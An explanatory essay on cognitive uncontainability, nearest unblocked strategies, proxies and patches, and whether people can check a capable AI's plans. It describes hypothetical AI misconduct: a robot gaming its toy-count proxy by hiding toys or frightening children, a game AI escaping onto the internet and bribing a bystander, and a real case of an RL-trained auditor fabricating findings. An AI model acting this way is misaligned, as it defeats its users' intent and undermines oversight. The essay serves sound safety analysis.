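# Cognitive uncontainability and nearest unblocked strategies: why planners find options nobody foresaw, and whether narrowing the search makes them safe

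## Plans, search and the two claims

Cognitive uncontainability and the nearest unblocked strategy are concepts in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Both concern systems that search many possible plans for one that works well, and whether people can make such a system safe by forbidding the plans they dislike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named them in 2015 on Arbital, a website planned as a successor to Wikipedia.

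Cognitive uncontainability is the claim that, in a complicated setting, people cannot think of every strategy a capable system might use or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. The system will therefore find some plans its designers never considered. Whether the claim holds depends on the setting. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gave the example of a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

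The claim about nearest unblocked strategies is that when designers forbid a harmful plan that a system's search favours, the search tends to settle on the most similar plan that the ban does not cover. Each further ban may produce another near copy of the harmful plan instead of the behaviour the designers wanted. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents this as a difficulty that designers should expect before they have seen it happen.

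### How a system searches for plans

Suppose a family asks a household robot to keep the living-room floor clear of toys. The robot's plan space is the set of all plans it could consider for that task. It includes both putting the toys in the toy box and throwing them out of the window.

Search is any process that generates candidate plans and keeps those that score well. In explicit planning, the system searches before it acts. Arbital breaks this into four steps: predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, look for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and output those actions. A person does this when they go to the airport to be in Oxford tomorrow, and a chess program does it when it picks a move by working out the replies. Some planners work backwards from the target outcome. They look for an event that would cause it, then for a cause of that event, and so on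 until they reach an action they can take now.

Training can produce much the same effect without forecasting. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, gives an example similar to the family's robot. If grabbing trash when trash is nearby earns a high reward, training strengthens the circuits in the robot's neural network that lead to grabbing. The robot doesn't need any idea of a clean floor. Arbital compares such systems to natural selection, which gave spiders webs that catch prey although it has no model of flies or anything else. Without a model, natural selection did not respond at once when people began to use birth control, whereas a planner with an up-to-date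 picture of the world could have changed course immediately.

Explicit planning and training both count as search because both go through possibilities and keep those that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a planning algorithm as searching through plans and a learning algorithm as searching through possible settings of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. They caution that the product of a search need not search itself. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap does not search for anything. A trained network can be the same, and most networks that classify images are. Whether a system searches depends on the procedure it runs internally, so its behaviour alone is not enough to tell.

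Training sometimes produces a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its designers had given it no planning procedure, but the researchers found plans inside the network that predicted the long-term effects of its actions. When they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed. The learned procedure resembled a search that runs forwards from the starting position and backwards from the goal at the same time. This is one agent in one puzzle, so it doesn't show how common such planners are, but it does mean we can't assume a system lacks a planner just because nobody built one in.

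Training can reinforce only behaviour that the system has actually tried, a limit that internal planning does not share. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways their rewards would have favoured, because they never happened on those cheats. Researchers have only recently begun to measure which habits spread during training and why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for quantifying the pressures involved.

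### Rich domains

The strategies a search can find depend on the domain, the part of the world where its plans take effect. A domain is rich relative to human intelligence when it meets two conditions. First, its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregular for people to find all the best ones by searching. Second, what people know about how the domain works gives them no easy way to establish that a given event is impossible or a given goal unreachable.

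Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. As Yudkowsky points out, people can play it perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Chess, taken purely as a set of rules, is somewhere in between, because no human can search it exhaustively but the rules strictly limit what any piece can do. A real game played across a table offers more ways to win. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of them, including annoying the opponent, bribing the opponent with candy, switching pieces while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

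The family's living room is also rich. Nobody in the house could list every way of getting a toy off a floor, and nothing they know about robots, sofas and small children rules out, for example, a robot that keeps the floor clear by frightening the children out of the room.

### Proxies and patches

A search needs a score that the system can measure. The family wants a tidy room, but the robot's camera provides a count of the toys visible on the floor. That count is a proxy, a measurable score that the system is selected on in place of what people want. If the robot pushes all the toys under the sofa, the count falls to zero but the room is no tidier. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose.

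AI developers face the same difficulty. A coding system might earn reward for each test its program passes, plus a score from a second model that judges the work. If some of the tests contain errors, a system that satisfies the faulty tests as well will outscore one that only writes correct code. In October 2026, Rosu and Wang's *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* reported a case from the AI company Anthropic, where they were training a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two scoring rules, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then changed the proxy itself by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, which proved harder to game, and by adding harmless models to the training so that the investigator would not raise false alarms.

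A more common repair leaves the proxy alone and adds a patch, which is a rule, penalty or block that excludes a bad plan someone has observed or foreseen. For example, the family might tell the robot never to push toys under the sofa. Suppose the robot looks for the plan x with the highest score U(x). The patch subtracts a penalty P(x), which is large for every plan that puts toys under the sofa and zero for every other plan, so the robot now looks for the plan with the highest U(x) − P(x). Plans outside the patch keep the same score. Pushing the toys under the rug therefore still scores well, and it is a natural candidate for the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the plan most like the forbidden one among those the patch does not cover.

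As patches pile up, they form a blacklist, which forbids particular plans, such as putting things under the sofa, under the rug or out of the window, and allows all others. A whitelist allows only the plans on it, such as putting blocks in the toy box and books on the shelf. The two lists might permit very similar behaviour at first. But when the plan space grows, for instance because the robot gets better software or a longer arm, only the blacklist allows the new plans by default. The whitelist blocks them until somebody approves them, even the good ones, so the family will have to add to it if they want the robot to cope with a new kind of toy.

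### Where the ideas come from

Arbital ended in 2017, and the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to the forum. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky had written roughly 250,000 words for the site, mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The entries on the two claims are encyclopedia-style essays that argue from definitions and imagined cases and report no experiments. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a guide to the collection, describes the entries from 2015 to 2017 as still excellent resources on key alignment ideas, though this praise is evidence of their influence more than of their truth.

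In 2017, Yudkowsky drew a practical lesson from the same way of thinking. *Minimality principle* proposes that the first advanced AI should do the least dangerous thinking that suffices for its job. It assumes a desperate situation in which every increase in the system's power adds to the danger, and later systems will destroy the world within months unless the first one prevents it. The principle ranks plans by the thinking they require of the AI, so a plan with few risky-looking physical steps could still be the wrong choice if devising it took a dangerous kind of thought.

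Yudkowsky's example of such a thought is the question "How can I achieve this end using strategies from across every possible domain?" The question is dangerous because its answers can range so widely. Arbital illustrates reasoning that crosses domains with a chain in which a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a hired car to drive to the supermarket for milk. An observer who watched only the chessboard would miss nearly all of this. If a robot searches only among ways of lifting and storing toys, its owners can more or less survey its possible plans. If it searches everything it knows, the family's credit card, the neighbours and the children's fears all become possible means to a clear floor.

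The principle allows searches across every domain, because Yudkowsky thought they would sometimes be necessary. The suggested design keeps routine work inside a single domain. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, each would need explicit permission, and operators would check the results before the system continued. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* connects the principle to two other proposals. One is mild optimisation, in which a system puts in only enough effort to meet a bounded goal. The other would have the system master engineering while avoiding detailed models of human minds. The case for narrowing the plans or searching less hard is that such measures change the search itself, whereas a patch affects only particular results.

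Yudkowsky asserts the danger of imminent destruction in his entry without arguing for it, and many readers will doubt it. The advice about permission can stand without that claim, because anyone who accepts that the results of a wider search are harder to foresee has some reason to want a closer look at them.

### The kinds of evidence

The claims that a capable planner's options cannot be listed in advance and that forbidding one plan leads to a similar one both rest on conceptual arguments. These can show what follows if a domain is rich and a search is strong, but not how often real systems meet those conditions. Theorems are firmer because they hold for every system that fits their definitions, but it is then uncertain whether any system of practical interest fits them.

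Observations can supply evidence that the arguments lack. Programs that imitate evolution have produced many solutions their makers did not expect, which shows that a search can surprise people even if it understands nothing. But people retell these cases because they are surprising, so the cases are poor evidence of how often such surprises happen. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a patch, or of adding options, by running the same system with and without the change, though usually in a setting far simpler than the real world. Developers' reports cover the large systems that people use, but developers choose what to publish and seldom have a controlled comparison.

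Human law has the longest record, because legislatures have for centuries forbidden profitable conduct and seen what people do next. That record can show whether near substitutes appear when the searchers are intelligent and the domain is as rich as any. But people also respect the spirit of a law, out of conscience or fear of what their neighbours will think, and Arbital concedes that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms.

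## The argument that a capable planner's options cannot be listed in advance

Suppose the family tries to list everything the robot might do to clear the floor. According to the argument for cognitive uncontainability, the list will miss something. The robot may be better than the family at finding plans, or it may be worse but consider kinds of plans that they don't. Either would make the list incomplete, provided that there are more possible plans than anyone can go through and that the robot searches widely among them.

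### Why nobody can predict a better player's every move

The argument usually starts from Vingean unpredictability, the idea that people cannot predict exactly what an agent more intelligent than they are will do. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who ran into the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of the rejection letter he got from the editor John Campbell, who told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

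IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. If you could predict its move in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore cannot predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe.

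The copying argument rules out only prediction by unaided thought, although *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result. As one Arbital reader pointed out, anyone could in principle find Deep Blue's exact move by doing its calculations with pen and paper. That would take far too long, but a second copy of the program could do it quickly. Testers can therefore find out what such a program does in any situation they set up. They learn much less about situations they did not think to set up, and those are where the program would use a plan missing from their list.

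The copying argument also allows a good deal of partial prediction. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, who said he played about two games of chess a year, wrote that he could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that he would not make a move that allowed checkmate on the next turn. He was less sure that Kasparov would keep his queen out of danger, because Kasparov might have a reason to sacrifice it that Yudkowsky had not seen.

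A beginner can list every legal move on any one turn, but not every line of play. If each side makes 40 moves and has about 30 to choose from each time, there are 30⁸⁰ possible games, a number with 119 digits. Failing to predict which option a player will choose is therefore different from failing to list the options. The copying argument shows only that people will fail to predict the choice. Whether they can list the options depends on the domain.

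### Predicting the result without the moves

People can still know how a game against a better player will probably end. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky could guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change those guesses, but it does lead him to predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

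His other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you are confident that it will end up at the airport, and you would be just as confident if the trip had started on the other side of town. To be confident, you do need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive there.

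When LessWrong reran the post, a reader objected that coin tosses fit the same description. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet the share of heads in a long series will be close to half, and the coin isn't aiming at anything. This is a fair point against treating the pattern as a mark of intelligence. But the coin forecast works because chance variations tend to cancel out, whereas the driver reaches the airport by responding to what happens on the way, such as taking another road if the police have closed one.

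Yudkowsky used an imaginary chess opponent to distinguish skill from randomness. For every position, he writes down how likely he thinks each of Kasparov's possible moves is, and a computer picks its move at random with those probabilities. His forecasts for the computer and Kasparov are identical on every turn, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

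Arbital explains the difference with expected scores. Let EU(x) be the program's own estimate of its chance of winning if it plays move x. The program plays z only if EU(z) > EU(y) for every other move y. An observer who thought z was a poor move now learns that the program rated it above all the alternatives, including several that looked good. It is unlikely that all of those were worse than they looked, so z is probably better than the observer thought. A move drawn at random would not give the observer this evidence. The two forecasts differ only because the observer can't calculate everything. Someone who could trace every possible game to its end could work out the chances of winning from the probabilities of the moves.

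Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, illustrates it with a modern chess program, Stockfish 17, and then extends it beyond chess. It argues that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

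The book's introduction draws a similar contrast between hard calls and easy calls. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes its examples of a lottery ticket, which will almost certainly lose, and an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which will melt although nobody can say where each molecule will go. These show that an outcome can be easier to predict than its details. But the ticket and the ice cube, like the coin, have no goals, so they give no reason to think that an AI will reach its goal.

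For an AI, as for the driver, the forecast requires some knowledge of the goal. Everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win. If the family knows only that their robot will achieve its goal, whatever that is, they know very little. Even if they are sure the goal is a camera count of zero, they can predict that the count will reach zero but not what will happen to the toys, the sofa or the children along the way.

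### How a weaker system can surprise people

A system doesn't have to be smarter than people to do something they didn't foresee. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might be less competent than a human overall and still search a part of a rich domain that humans struggle to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms, including the well-known stories about evolved programs, can be seen this way.

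Suppose the robot practises in a simulated living room, where it tries a million random sequences of arm movements. A four-year-old understands living rooms much better than the robot does, but no four-year-old has tried that many. One of the robot's sequences might flick the toys onto the top of a bookcase, where the camera can't see them.

This version of the argument rests on examples, because the copying argument doesn't apply to it. Someone who could predict all of a clumsy robot's movements would only learn to be equally clumsy. This version is also less reassuring, since people can rely on neither an incompetent searcher's method nor its result, while the passenger can count on a competent driver to reach the airport.

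### Games on paper and games in the world

A system can surprise people only in a domain that leaves room for surprises, whether the system is stronger or weaker than they are. Tic-tac-toe on paper leaves almost none. Its nine squares can be filled in only 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 362,880 orders, and many of those are mirror images of one another or continue after somebody has won.

Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the machine can affect nothing but the board. He imagines a tic-tac-toe player that isn't confined to the game's simple rules. It uses its transistors as a radio, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

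Chess changes in the same way when two people play it in a real room. Some of the extra options are within the rules, such as choosing a move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent. Others break the rules, such as bribing the referee or drugging the opponent. A player might also promise to lose some future games in return for winning this one. Or they might get what they wanted from winning, such as the prize money, by means unrelated to chess. These last options are especially hard to list because they depend on why the player wanted to win.

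Which of these options a program has depends on what it can affect and what it searches. Stockfish searches positions on a chessboard and has no representation of referees or candy, so getting better at chess will not lead it to bribe anyone. But a language model that is trying to win at chess and also controls the computer running the game could consider editing the file that records where the pieces are.

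### The one-in-three threshold

Arbital's entry on rich domains claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or could be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with many others. A plan may therefore work through something that seemed irrelevant. To make "almost all" and "could be" more precise, the entry says that people should give every superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than they are, at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable. It exempts only systems whose options are no more complicated than those of a machine that reports whether a statement is provable from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics.

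The entry gives no calculation or data to support this number. The appeal to entanglement might persuade a reader that surprising routes exist, but it doesn't explain why the probability should be one in three rather than one in ten or nine in ten. If almost all real domains are rich, one would expect a probability close to one, at least for a system that can act freely in them. But somebody who accepts the one-in-three threshold can still think that a given superintelligence is more likely than not to be containable.

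It makes more sense as a rule of caution. Engineers who saw a one-in-three chance that a bridge would behave in unforeseen ways would keep it closed, and they would probably do the same at one in twenty. The exact figure hardly matters for caution, but a figure chosen for that purpose is not evidence about how many domains are rich. It also applies only to superintelligence, so it gives no estimate for a clumsy robot that waves its arm a million times.

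### Limits set by known laws

Some domains have limits that no amount of intelligence will remove. No plan will get more energy out of the robot's battery than it holds. Prediction also has limits, which AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* illustrates with a ball bouncing between round disks. It follows two paths that start in almost the same place.

Suppose two possible paths of a ball are a tiny distance d apart when the ball hits a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, the paths leave it at angles that differ by at least 2d/R. When the ball reaches the next disk, a distance L away, the gap is at least about 2L/R times as wide. If L is five times R, the gap grows at least tenfold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then reaches a centimetre within eight bounces. People can therefore rule out any plan that depends on knowing in advance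 where the ball will be after twenty bounces.

The definition of a rich domain allows for such cases, since a domain is rich only to the extent that its known mechanics don't set firm limits. The disagreement is over how much the limits exclude. Many of them rule out certain results but leave the choice of methods open, and a planner that can't forecast a process may still be able to interfere with it. Pinball players, for example, use the flippers, or cheat by tilting the table, instead of calculating twenty bounces ahead.

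Limits on what a machine can affect are more useful, because they apply to its methods. If a program can only choose a square on a tic-tac-toe board, people can list its options. Yudkowsky would reply that every computer is part of the extremely complicated real world, and that the program may be able to do more than its designers think. No precaution could fully answer this objection, since one can always imagine another transistor serving as a radio. Somebody who has to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe needs to take the objection seriously, but somebody who wants to know what an ordinary chess program will probably do tomorrow can ignore it.

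### Whether capable systems look for the highest-scoring plan

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has questioned a different assumption, that a capable system goes through all the plans it can and takes the one with the highest score. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) first describes what goes wrong if a system does work this way. Every method of scoring plans overrates some of them. A system that picks the highest-scoring plan therefore tends to pick an overrated one, and this problem, known as the optimizer's curse, gets worse as the system considers more plans.

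Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans scores on average about 1.5 too high, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 3.2 too high. A real-world planner has vastly more plans to choose from, and some may have high scores that are completely wrong. Turner and Baker expect a superintelligence to find such plans even if its task is only to pet dogs, move a single strawberry or play tic-tac-toe.

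So far this supports Yudkowsky's view that a strong search over a rich domain will turn up things nobody planned for. But Turner denies that a capable system has to search this way. He gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can give him one of two motives.

In one version, the boy cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work. As he gets cleverer, he discovers flaws in her judgement. For instance, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that keep her son near the gym. Eventually he works out that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at the right angle would raise her rating from the usual eight or nine to ten million.

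In the other version, the boy cares about working hard. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) describes the boy's first day at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he foresees that if he stays with them he will daydream in maths, so he changes the subject to a homework problem and starts walking away. He makes plans and judges them, but he never looks for a plan that would fool his own judgement, because that wouldn't get any work done.

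A correspondent suggested to Turner that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that the boy could make serious mistakes like this, but replied that the boy would not be seeking them out. Turner also accepts that choosing the highest-scoring plan is safe if the designers give a good score only to a few plans they have specified themselves. The problem arises when the system has to find a plan that the designers could not have specified, which is often why people want a capable planner.

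It is less clear that a powerful system could be like the hard-working boy. In a LessWrong discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust? Why?*, one participant could not think of any reinforcement-learning design that might scale up to a strong general AI without searching for inputs that fool its value function, its internal estimate of how good things are. The participant was willing to trust Gato, a model that DeepMind trained to imitate recorded examples of text and behaviour, but expected it to struggle to handle new tasks or exceed human abilities. If so, imitation would be safer but would lack much of what people want from a planner.

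*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* suggests that competence could gradually remove such restraint. A person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, and so leaves free money on the ground, will be annoyed on Wednesday and try not to do it again. Competent research requires at least some long-term goals, and these create a similar incentive to merge or remove goals that apply only in certain contexts. Gillen acknowledges that this incentive varies in strength and that it is unclear how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

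*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay by two philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, is more optimistic about agents that run on language models. These agents store their goals in ordinary language, and the essay argues that people can predict them from what they want and believe, much as people predict one another. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of how they train such agents, and that kind of training can reward a method no person would have thought of. Besides, the airport passenger, who also predicts from wants and beliefs, knows where the car is going but couldn't list the routes it might take.

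Even if Turner is right, the mother cannot list everything her hard-working son might do. She probably didn't foresee that he would use a homework problem to get away from his friends. Turner's objection changes how much she should worry about the plans she missed. A son who cares about working hard will mostly surprise her with new ways of getting work done, but one who cares only about her ratings will look for plans she would misjudge.

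## Plans nobody thought of and plans nobody would recognise as working

Suppose the family's robot has to describe each plan before carrying it out. The family then only have to judge the plan, not foresee it. Whether they can judge it depends on why they hadn't thought of it.

Inventing a plan, seeing that it works when somebody shows it to you, and understanding it once somebody has explained it are different abilities. Few people could have invented the zip, but most can see what it does after playing with one for a moment. However, someone who has never heard of radio waves could study a radio's circuit diagram for a week without expecting music to come out, though they would understand it after some physics lessons.

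An agent's cognitive uncontainability is weak if people would not have thought of its plan but could see that the plan works when they look at it. It is strong if they would still not expect the plan to work until they had learned further facts. Arbital has a name only for the strong form, which Yudkowsky describes as an agent winning with options that people could not invent and would not understand from a glimpse in advance. An agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain but not in another, and no agent is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe on paper.

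### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's standard example is a medieval householder who wants a cooler house. The householder understands the problem and has sensible ideas, such as moving somewhere colder or leading water from the river through the living room. But thinking harder would not produce the idea of an air conditioner, because it relies on physical laws nobody knew at the time.

An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a closed loop. An electric compressor squeezes the vapour, which heats it, and the vapour then flows through an outdoor coil, where it loses heat and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into low-pressure pipe, where it evaporates, becomes cold and takes up heat from the room before returning to the compressor.

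If the householder had an exact drawing of all this, they would see pipes, a fan and a sealed pump, and would have no reason to expect cold air. They would first have to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a motor. An explanation could build on the familiar practice of cooling water by evaporation in porous jars. Seeing the machine switched on would also convince them, even if they never learned why it worked.

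Arbital suggests that for most practical problems, the best solution modern science could provide, with plenty of money, is one that nobody in the tenth century could have verified. That is easy to believe about curing an infection or sending a message to another continent, but less obvious for settling a quarrel between neighbours or keeping a floor clear of toys, where new physics adds little.

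### Reasons to expect such plans from an AI

Arbital's first argument for strong uncontainability is that some domains are complicated and only partly understood. Its main example is human psychology, where many of the tricks people have discovered came as a surprise. Optical illusions, hypnosis and the afterimage from a bright light show that the brain responds to some inputs in ways people would not predict.

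These examples show that unknown effects exist, but not that they are powerful. Bribes, threats and flattery can persuade a guard to open a door, but people recognise that these methods could work as soon as they hear them described. That makes them examples of weak uncontainability. The argument still has some force because nobody has a theory of the mind good enough to rule out stronger effects.

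The second argument is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the technology of the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have found all the laws of nature. This is better evidence, because it draws on many inventions in many fields. But those inventions took a thousand years of measurement and trial. History therefore shows how much a planner can gain from facts that others lack, but not how quickly a cleverer planner could get those facts. Even knowing how an air conditioner works, a modern engineer alone in a medieval village could not build one.

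However, Arbital points out that people know some domains very well. Chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's electrons but leave its nucleus alone, and a lead nucleus has 82 protons while a gold nucleus has 79. This knowledge is about as secure as such knowledge gets, but it rules out only one way of making gold. At the CERN laboratory, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other at enormous speed sometimes lose three protons and become gold.

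Arbital's other counterargument is based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. If a loophole in physics allowed travel faster than light, visitors could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. So their absence is some evidence against the loophole. Arbital calls this evidence weak. It also bears only on powers that would be visible across interstellar distances, so it can't help us judge whether there is an unknown way to manipulate a guard.

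### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

If an AI's plans are only weakly uncontainable, people can review them. The family could never have listed everything the robot might propose, but when it suggests hoisting the toys to the ceiling in a net, they can see that this would clear the floor and that the net might fall on somebody. A reviewer has to judge both whether a plan would work and what side effects it would have, and people can miss the side effects even when the plan would obviously work.

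The reviewers cannot tell from the description of a strongly uncontainable plan whether it will work. They might reject everything they don't understand, but then they would lose the plans they most wanted a capable system for. Even that may not protect them, because a plan that works through facts they don't know can look harmless. A medieval guard checking for weapons, for example, would probably mistake an air conditioner for a box of scrap metal and let it through.

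In a 2022 essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky concluded from this that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. The output would have to bring about what he calls a pivotal act, something large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The later edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, begins the argument by claiming that a powerful AI searches options people do not, and that its outputs have their effects through a world people only partly understand. People cannot perform a pivotal act now, so the argument holds that any AI able to do so must have worked out something they don't know, if only that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to trace everything the plan would do.

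One step in this argument is too quick, because Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if the plan depends on facts that stay hidden when people read it, as with the air conditioner. An AI might instead know something its reviewers don't and be able to show it to them. People who can't find their way out of a maze, for example, don't know which route leads out, but they can easily check a route that somebody has drawn for them.

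The history of refrigeration gives Yudkowsky some support. Around 1930, American chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they neither burned nor poisoned anyone. The chemists knew how a refrigerator worked, but Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments then had time to restrict them. Yudkowsky worries that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody able to correct it.

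Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that in almost every area of research and development, checking something is much easier than producing it. Designing a computer chip takes years, but finding out whether it runs takes much less time. Christiano also rejects the idea that safety has to come from one pivotal act. He argues that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly that other systems are unsafe. People would then have many modest outputs to check.

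Another researcher, John Wentworth, thinks checking is often hard because people don't know what to look for. As evidence, Wentworth uses the objects in an ordinary house in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), expecting that close research into almost any of them, such as the chair, the keyboard or the refrigerator, would turn up a flaw that makes life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. For example, a chair may feel comfortable in the shop but give its owner a sore neck months later.

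Several readers objected that Christiano had only said that checking is easier than making, which can be true even if both are hard. Wentworth answered that this comparison doesn't matter for AI, because people can't safely hand over the work if there is even one property that they need for their survival and cannot verify, however many others they can check. That seems right for a single system that could kill everyone. But in Christiano's series of modest contributions, a missed flaw might only mean a bad piece of research that somebody corrects later.

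Wentworth and Christiano had already tested their disagreement on an air conditioner. Portable models with one hose blow indoor air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air. Wentworth thought buyers accepted one-hose models only because they didn't notice the problem. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), he predicted that a second hose would increase the indoor-outdoor temperature difference by at least 50%, while Christiano estimated 33 to 43%. Wentworth made a second hose out of cardboard and measured the room's temperature with several thermometers. The difference grew by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

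He then found that the room stayed about 7°C cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so his chosen measure had mostly missed what he meant to test. Compared with the room's temperature when the machine was off, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling on the high setting, from 1.4°C to 2.8°C. But he chose that comparison after seeing the data, and one reader pointed out that the one-hose machine had made the room perfectly comfortable. The test also covered only one machine in one room. Still, both men understood the physics and mispredicted the result because of the poor measure, which gives some support to Wentworth's view of why checking is hard.

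### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

Chess offers a cleaner test of what people can learn from a system better than they are. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

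The researchers treated a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores a tree of possible continuations. Suppose its activity at a given step is z⁺ in the continuation it prefers and z⁻ in a worse one. The researchers searched for the simplest v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, so that v picks out something the preferred continuation has more of. They also reversed the inequality to look for concepts that the preferred continuation avoids.

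This produced many candidate concepts, most of them not worth teaching. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns in AlphaZero's games described those concepts no better than the patterns in human games did.

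Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with the lines of play it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
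| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did no better on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Players normally avoid this trade because they count the queen as nine points and the other two pieces as six together. Here it leaves White better off, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

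The grandmasters called some of these ideas clever and others unnatural, and one said a solution was very nice but hard to spot. This fits weak uncontainability, because they could not find the plan but appreciated it when they saw how it continued. But the study measured whether they could find moves, and did not separately test whether they would have recognised AlphaZero's first move as good without seeing the follow-up.

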